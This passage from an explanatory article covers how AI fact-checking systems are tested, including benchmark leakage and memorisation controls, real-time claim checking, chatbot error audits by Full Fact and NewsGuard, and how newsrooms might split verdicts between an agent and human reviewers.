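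Many of the original labels were too strict. Although the audit removed some supported examples as ambiguous, the number of supported examples rose from 872 to 897, while the number of unsupported examples fell from 869 to 693. A judge could therefore lose points for accepting a fair paraphrase. This may be one reason why even the best judges on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard score below 80%. But Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% figure to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced their sample.

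They also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the general models. With these examples, o1 had the best score of all, 88.7, and GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of examples, so the choice of examples hardly mattered. Papers that compare a new specialised judge only with a large model that has no examples therefore make the new judge look better than it is.

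Small judges did worst on claims that require combining several facts. Seo and colleagues raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 81.1 to 83.8 by adding 25,200 artificial examples of this kind to older training data.

### When the answer has already been published

Fact-checkers have published their verdicts on most real claims in these tests, so a search may return those verdicts. This happened in the 2024 AVeriTeC contest because of a mistake with date formats. For the 1,215 newest test claims, the collection included pages newer than the claim, including fact-checks of the same claim. The mistake did not affect the 1,000 older claims.

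Systems scored an average of 0.27 on the older claims and 0.30 on the newer ones, and the leak probably helped some of them. AIC CTU, which used the collection, scored ten points higher on the newer claims. Of the three systems that used Google instead, one gained only two points and the other two did slightly worse. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite the one that gained as a reason to doubt that the leak gave any group of systems much of an advantage.

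To control for this, a tester can block fact-checking sites and any pages newer than the claim, then search the remaining pages for the claim next to words such as "false" or "debunked". Dates on web pages are often wrong, so it helps to run the test with and without any suspicious pages and compare the scores. In normal use, there is no reason to hide a good fact-check from the system.

### When the model remembers the claim

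A model's training data may also include information about a claim. The claims in the 2025 contest date from January to December 2024, and Akhtar and colleagues estimate that the training data of Qwen3, the most popular model among the teams, runs to March 2025. Blocking web pages doesn't remove an answer the model learned in training.

The simplest control is to run the same model on the claims without any evidence. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) did this with 300 claims about facts in a knowledge graph. Giving the models evidence from the graph raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-4o mini and 9.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini. These gains measure the evidence's contribution better than the full score does, because the models would have judged some claims correctly without it. A stronger control is to use only claims about events after the model's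 training data ends.

Another control is to reverse claims that a model gets right. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 85 claims that all 16 tested models had judged correctly and had a model rewrite them so that true claims became false and false claims became true. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Some of this fall was inevitable, because they had picked claims that every model happened to get right. The rewritten claims may also be harder for other reasons, such as an added "never", but a model that checked the evidence should not have lost 32 points.

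### When the wording gives the label away

A program that knows nothing about the world can predict a claim's label from the claim alone, as a simple classifier did on ClimateCheck. When annotators create false claims by negating true sentences, as they often did for FEVER, words like "not" may become more common in false claims and so hint at the label.

A simple word-count classifier can test whether the wording of claims gives clues to their labels, because it contains no stored facts about world events. If it does clearly better than always giving the most common label, the wording contains clues. Running a language model without evidence can't show this, since the model could be using memorized facts instead.

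The remedy is to use pairs of claims that differ in one detail and have opposite labels, such as "Port Ellery used less water in 2024 than in 2023" and "Port Ellery used more water in 2024 than in 2023". Both claims come with the same evidence. The checker earns a point only if it gets both right, so one that always answers "refuted" scores zero.

### Scoring each step separately

A single score doesn't show which step went wrong. FactArena, a benchmark Lin and colleagues published in January 2026, rates 16 models on splitting a claim, gathering evidence and justifying a verdict. Its 400 original claims come from HOVER and FEVEROUS, two sets of complex claims based on Wikipedia.

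Since there is no single right way to split a claim or summarise evidence, four judge models compared the work of two models at a time, about 13,000 times in all. Lin and colleagues turned the results into ratings like those of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

| Model | Splitting | Evidence | Overall | Verdict accuracy |
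|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1188 | 1352 | 1320 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1096 | 1130 | 1128 | 55.1% |
| o4 mini | 1081 | 1130 | 1108 | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1046 | 1066 | 1084 | 66.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 920 | 917 | 920 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 940 | 908 | 905 | 34.7% |

By this formula, o3 would win 75% of its comparisons with DeepSeek-R1, which came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct verdicts but came fourth overall. Lin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone doesn't fully measure a model's ability to check facts.

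That is probably true, but the ratings have problems too. The judges' joint votes matched those of human experts only 75% of the time, and a judge may prefer a fuller or more polished text to a more accurate one. This could explain why DeepSeek-R1 came second despite 55.1% accuracy. All four judges were also being rated, although none judged its own work.

The evidence step was also a weak test of searching, because each model received only the title and snippet of the first Google result for the claim. The prompt included an instruction to reject a claim if any part lacked support. A model that followed this instruction strictly would reject many true claims, which may explain Claude Sonnet 4's very low accuracy.

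Each model built on its own earlier steps, so splitting a claim badly could also make its evidence and justification worse. To measure one step by itself, a tester has to give it correct input.

### How to test a checker

A test for a new checker should use claims and sources like those it will meet in use, because rankings can reverse from one dataset to another. For a checker that is right about 80% of the time, the margin of error is roughly 8 points either way with 100 claims, 4 points with 400 and 2.5 points with 1,000. The margin for a rare label depends on how many claims have that label. With 17 conflicting claims, as in the 2025 AVeriTeC test, a measured recall of 50% could be off by 24 points. A better test would include at least 100 claims for each label and then weight the results by how common the labels are in practice.

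Two versions of a checker should judge the same claims, and only the claims that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose that among 400 claims the new version corrects 30 mistakes and makes 18 new ones. Its accuracy is three percentage points higher, but if the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine.

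The people who label the claims should not see the checker's verdicts, since a fluent explanation can persuade them that a wrong verdict is right. Two people should label each claim independently, using written rules, and a third should settle disagreements. Claims that remain ambiguous should have a separate score. After the test, someone should review the claims on which the checker and the label disagree, as Seo and colleagues did. They should also review a random sample of the claims on which the two agree, because a review limited to disagreements can raise the checker's score but never lower it.

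Real texts may contain too few errors for a useful test, so a tester can plant some. For example, the tester can take 100 claims that the evidence supports and change one detail in a copy of each, such as a number, a date, a qualifier or a cause. The originals are as important as the altered copies because they show how often the checker rejects true claims. Suppose it rejects 80 of the altered claims and 30 of the originals. At those rates, in a text with 950 true claims and 50 false ones, it would catch 40 errors and raise 285 false alarms. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so the test should include some natural errors too. In the DeepFact study, specialists working alone got only 61% of mostly planted claims right, so a checker that misses a few errors isn't necessarily worse than a person.

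Finally, each step needs its own score, with correct input from the step before:

| Step | Input | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting sub-claims | the original text | share of hand-marked claims found, share of sub-claims that the text entails |
| Searching | correct sub-claims | share for which a person finds the evidence sufficient |
| Judging | correct sub-claims and evidence | precision and recall for each label |
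| Combining verdicts | correct verdicts on the sub-claims | share of whole claims with the right verdict |
| Whole system | the original text | accuracy, coverage, selective error and cost |

Suppose a checker gets 62% of its verdicts right by itself, 70% when given correct sub-claims, and 84% when also given sufficient evidence. Errors in extracting sub-claims then lower its accuracy by about 8 points, errors in searching by 14, and errors in judging and combining by the remaining 16. A perfect search would raise the original 62% by some 14 points, but with perfect extraction as well, the checker would still be wrong about one claim in six.

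## Checking new claims, and the work left to people

All of these tests need claims with known verdicts, which exist only after someone has had time to investigate. But people often want an answer within hours, when few sources have reported on a claim and the reports are still changing. In this invented example, someone posts at 9:00 that a chemical spill has made Port Ellery's tap water unsafe to drink:

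| Time | New evidence | Verdict on the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | none apart from the post | not enough information |
| 10:30 | The local newspaper writes that residents smell chemicals and the utility is investigating. | not enough information |
| 12:30 | The utility announces that its tests found the water safe to drink. | refuted |
| 17:00 | The regulator finds solvent in the reservoir, and the utility withdraws its statement. | supported |

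"Refuted" is the right verdict on the evidence available at 12:30, but a test that used the evening's verdict as the answer would mark it wrong. A fairer test would compare the system with people who judged the claim at the same time.

### A test on claims less than a day old

In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) compared the verdicts of a system called RealTiCheck with those of seven professional fact-checkers. RealTiCheck searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models to decide whether the evidence supports it. Over six days, the fact-checkers judged 174 claims less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. RealTiCheck has only two verdicts, supported and not supported, so it gives a rumour that nobody has investigated the same label as one that the evidence refutes.

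On older claims from existing test sets, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. Keeping only mainstream news as evidence improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, keeping only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. The large effect of the relevance filter fits the finding by Pavlíček and colleagues that judges treat related pages as if they settled a claim. The mainstream filter may help less with new claims, because a small local site could report a spill hours before any national newspaper does.

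RealTiCheck calls a claim supported if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. Suppose it finds ten relevant articles about the spill. Four say that the water is unsafe, and six say only that the utility is investigating. A majority vote rejects the claim, and so does a threshold of 75%, but a threshold of 25% accepts it. Arya and colleagues were surprised that majority votes often did worse than other thresholds. They recommend choosing the threshold to suit the work:

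| Share of evidence that must support the claim | Result on the new claims | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | precision of 0.88 for "supported" | routine work, where false approvals are the main worry |
| 25% | F1 of 0.83 for "supported" | emergencies, where missing a true report is the main worry |

At 75%, the fact-checkers disagreed with about 12 of every 100 "supported" verdicts, so an editor who didn't check those claims would miss some bad ones. Precision is probably lower at 25%. If it is at most 0.88 there, an F1 of 0.83 means recall is at least 0.79, so the system recognises at least about four in five supported claims.

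That would help a newsroom find true warnings early during a spill. But someone should read the evidence before publishing anything, because the four articles in the example may all repeat the 9:00 post. If the system published its verdicts without human review, the stricter threshold would be safer even in an emergency.

On claims where all the fact-checkers agreed, the system's F1 score for "supported" was 0.87. Some of its apparent errors may therefore be on claims that professionals also disagree about, although unanimous claims are probably easier too. The F1 score for a label also depends on how common that label is. If 71% of the claims were supported, a program that always answered "supported" would score 0.83.

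### Asking a chatbot about a new rumour

Many people ask a general chatbot instead of a specialised system. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking five models about false claims just before it published articles on those claims, and again afterwards. Its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and sent it to the models through the companies' developer interfaces.

In the first five months, they found 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and six after. Several models sometimes made the same error or misread the same picture, so the counts for individual models add up to more:

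| Model | Errors before publication | Errors after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate error rates from these counts. All but six of the errors before publication were about pictures or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* points out that the picture doesn't match real photos of the damage.

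OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures. This objection is serious because a model that can't open a link may guess. That may explain why two models described a fake picture of a political rally as the back of a bus and a car boot sale. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, when articles debunking the claims were already online.

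Those articles can lead models to correct their answers. All the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture did so after Full Fact published its article. But a correction can introduce a new mistake. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, also found that chatbots do worse when fact-checkers haven't caught up with the news. In its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated a false claim or failed to answer 40% of the time in June 2025 and 25% in July. NewsGuard suggests the rate fell because July had fewer breaking stories, whereas in June the news had moved faster than the fact-checks.

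*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna and Yan, 2025) measured how much a finished fact-check helps models rate a claim. It tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). Web search brought only moderate gains, even though the fact-checks were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled macro-F1 on average.

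Such a summary largely contains the answer, so this result shows how well a model can use someone else's fact-check. A claim made an hour ago has no such summary, and many older claims don't either. Arya and colleagues cite a study in which only 6.5% of the claims checked by Snopes and PolitiFact between 2016 and 2022 matched.

Chatbots have done better in other tests. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass on these falsehoods uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. But when NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims in the news, they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). Such results depend heavily on which claims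 the testers choose and how long the claims have been circulating.

When a new claim is in a language other than English, a chatbot may also miss local evidence about it. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, tested six chatbots on current news from six regional BBC services. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, although only one of the six services publishes in English.

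### Wrong answers on social platforms

On the social platform X, a wrong answer can also mislead people who never asked the question. In June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran, people spread a false claim that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard found that six of 11 chatbots repeated the claim six days after its first version appeared online. The automated X accounts of Grok and Perplexity, which users often ask for fact-checks, also confirmed it. Perplexity's account cited "multiple credible reports", which may have been copies of one another.

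NewsGuard's example and Full Fact's trial show the kinds of errors Grok makes, but they don't show how often its public replies agree with fact-checkers. Full Fact tested Grok through the developer interface, and NewsGuard's example is a single claim.

X also lets AI programs draft Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under posts. A note appears only if enough users who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. People therefore decide which drafts are published, but they can still approve a mistake, especially while no independent evidence is available.

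### Full Fact's daily benchmark

After its trial, Full Fact began a longer test, which it describes in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. Every day, Full Fact gives models the same questions and judges whether the answers are accurate, up to date, open about their sources and uncertainty, consistent over time, and balanced on civic matters.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks and analyses the answers to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news article apparently about the same report, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

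Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. The models made subtler errors, presenting old information as current or giving the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The better results don't contradict the earlier trial, because these questions are mostly about established policies that have official pages.

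The daily questions also show when a model changes its answer. A different answer is fine if the facts have changed, but if no new evidence has appeared, at least one of the answers is probably wrong. Any newsroom can check its own agent the same way by running important claims again.

### An agent that checks pictures overnight

Pictures caused most of the errors in Full Fact's trial, but an agent with better tools may handle them well. Caulfield (2026), who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, describes testing one in *Manual fact-checking is over*. He tuned the agent on about 200 examples, then ran it overnight without supervision on 82 new pictures from X. He judged the results far beyond what almost any person could do.

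One picture seemed to show the actor John Cena in public in a red floral dress. The agent found a photograph of him on a 2023 film set, wearing a black T-shirt and a miniskirt. Both pictures showed the same paper in his hand, white car and pattern on the wall, so the agent concluded that someone had added the dress. In another picture, supposedly of a shopping trip in 2004, it noticed that a game on the shelf was an edition released in 2005.

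The agent didn't have to guess from a link and could search for the original picture. This, along with newer models, may explain much of the difference from Full Fact's results. But Caulfield built the agent, judged its work himself, and gives no count of errors. His examples show what it can do at its best, and an independent reviewer would need to check all 82 to find out how often it fails.

Caulfield writes that the output "requires human validation". The agent also couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark that some companies put in AI-generated images, so he checked a few pictures for it by hand. He found in about thirty seconds that one picture of President Kennedy had been made or edited with AI. He expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a process run largely by AI. If so, reviewing will become their main work. At ten minutes per picture, one night's output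 would take a person almost 14 hours to review.

### How readers respond to a machine's verdict

Readers don't automatically distrust a verdict from a machine. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment with 291 people in the United States. They saw six headlines in mock social media posts, some labelled as checked by AI and others as checked by people. Some participants saw no explanation for a "false" label, while others saw one that either cited contradicting evidence or pointed to suspicious wording.

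Overall, participants trusted AI and people about equally. They considered machines objective but lacking in human judgment, and these views cancelled out. They trusted AI more to spot warning signs in a text, and people more to piece together evidence. They also preferred some explanation to none.

Trusting both checkers equally is good only if both deserve it, and an explanation can make a wrong verdict more convincing. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports a warning from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems. They may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system is more likely to be right than they are.

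In the DeepFact audits, even specialists who had formed their own view beforehand occasionally gave up a correct verdict after reading the agent's argument. A reviewer who sees the agent's verdict first has no view of their own to compare it with.

Despite these risks, chatbots may not leave the public worse informed overall. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that about one in eight voters used chatbots for information around a general election, and found little evidence that this made people less informed. But most questions about politics are easier to check than an hour-old rumour.

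### What the agent may decide

How much an agent should decide by itself depends on how good the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do. A workable division for a newsroom might look like this:

| Situation | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted fact-check covers exactly the same claim | answers and links to it | reviews a random sample |
| A primary record settles a claim, and a mistake would do little harm | gives a verdict and quotes the record | reviews a random sample |
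| The claim is new and all reports have one origin | answers "not enough information" and searches again every hour | contacts witnesses or officials |
| Sources conflict, or the verdict changes without new evidence | collects the evidence on each side | decides |
| A mistake could endanger people or ruin someone's reputation | proposes a verdict | decides before anyone publishes it |

The agent needs to check that an earlier fact-check covers the same claim. A verdict that an old photograph doesn't show Belfast, for example, doesn't settle whether it shows Southampton. A person has to do any work that goes beyond written records, such as interviewing an expert or asking a utility for its test results.

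Fact-checkers still have good reason to write the published articles themselves. Struß and colleagues report that machine-written fact-checking articles are considerably worse than those by experts, mainly because they lack a coherent argument built from the evidence. At Full Fact, people write every article and colleagues review it, according to the newsletter News Machines. Caulfield's examples suggest that agents can already write good short explanations, so this part of the work may change soon.

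### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can only correct an agent if its record shows how it reached the verdict. For the claim about the spill, the record at 12:40 might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original claim | "Chemical spill in Port Ellery, tap water NOT safe!!", with a link and a saved copy, posted at 9:00 |
| Last search | 12:40 |
| Evidence | "Our tests found the water safe to drink", from the utility's website at 12:30, with a link and a saved copy |
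| Origins | three news articles support the same verdict, but all quote the utility |
| Searches without results | the regulator's website, the hospital's public notices |
| Weaknesses | the utility has an interest in the answer and hasn't published its measurements |
| What would change the verdict | a test by the regulator |
| Proposed verdict | refuted, on the utility's word alone |

Caulfield's agent already links each statement to its evidence, so a reviewer can check the statements one by one. The saved copies matter because a post or an official statement may disappear during the day. The reviewer can use the list of failed searches to decide where to look next, and phone the regulator instead of repeating the agent's work.

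The proposed verdict comes last so that the reviewer can form an opinion first. Here a careful reviewer would probably publish "The utility says the water is safe, but nobody has confirmed this" instead of calling the claim false. When the regulator finds solvent at 17:00, the system should reopen the claim and alert the reviewer, who can send a correction to everyone who received the earlier answer.
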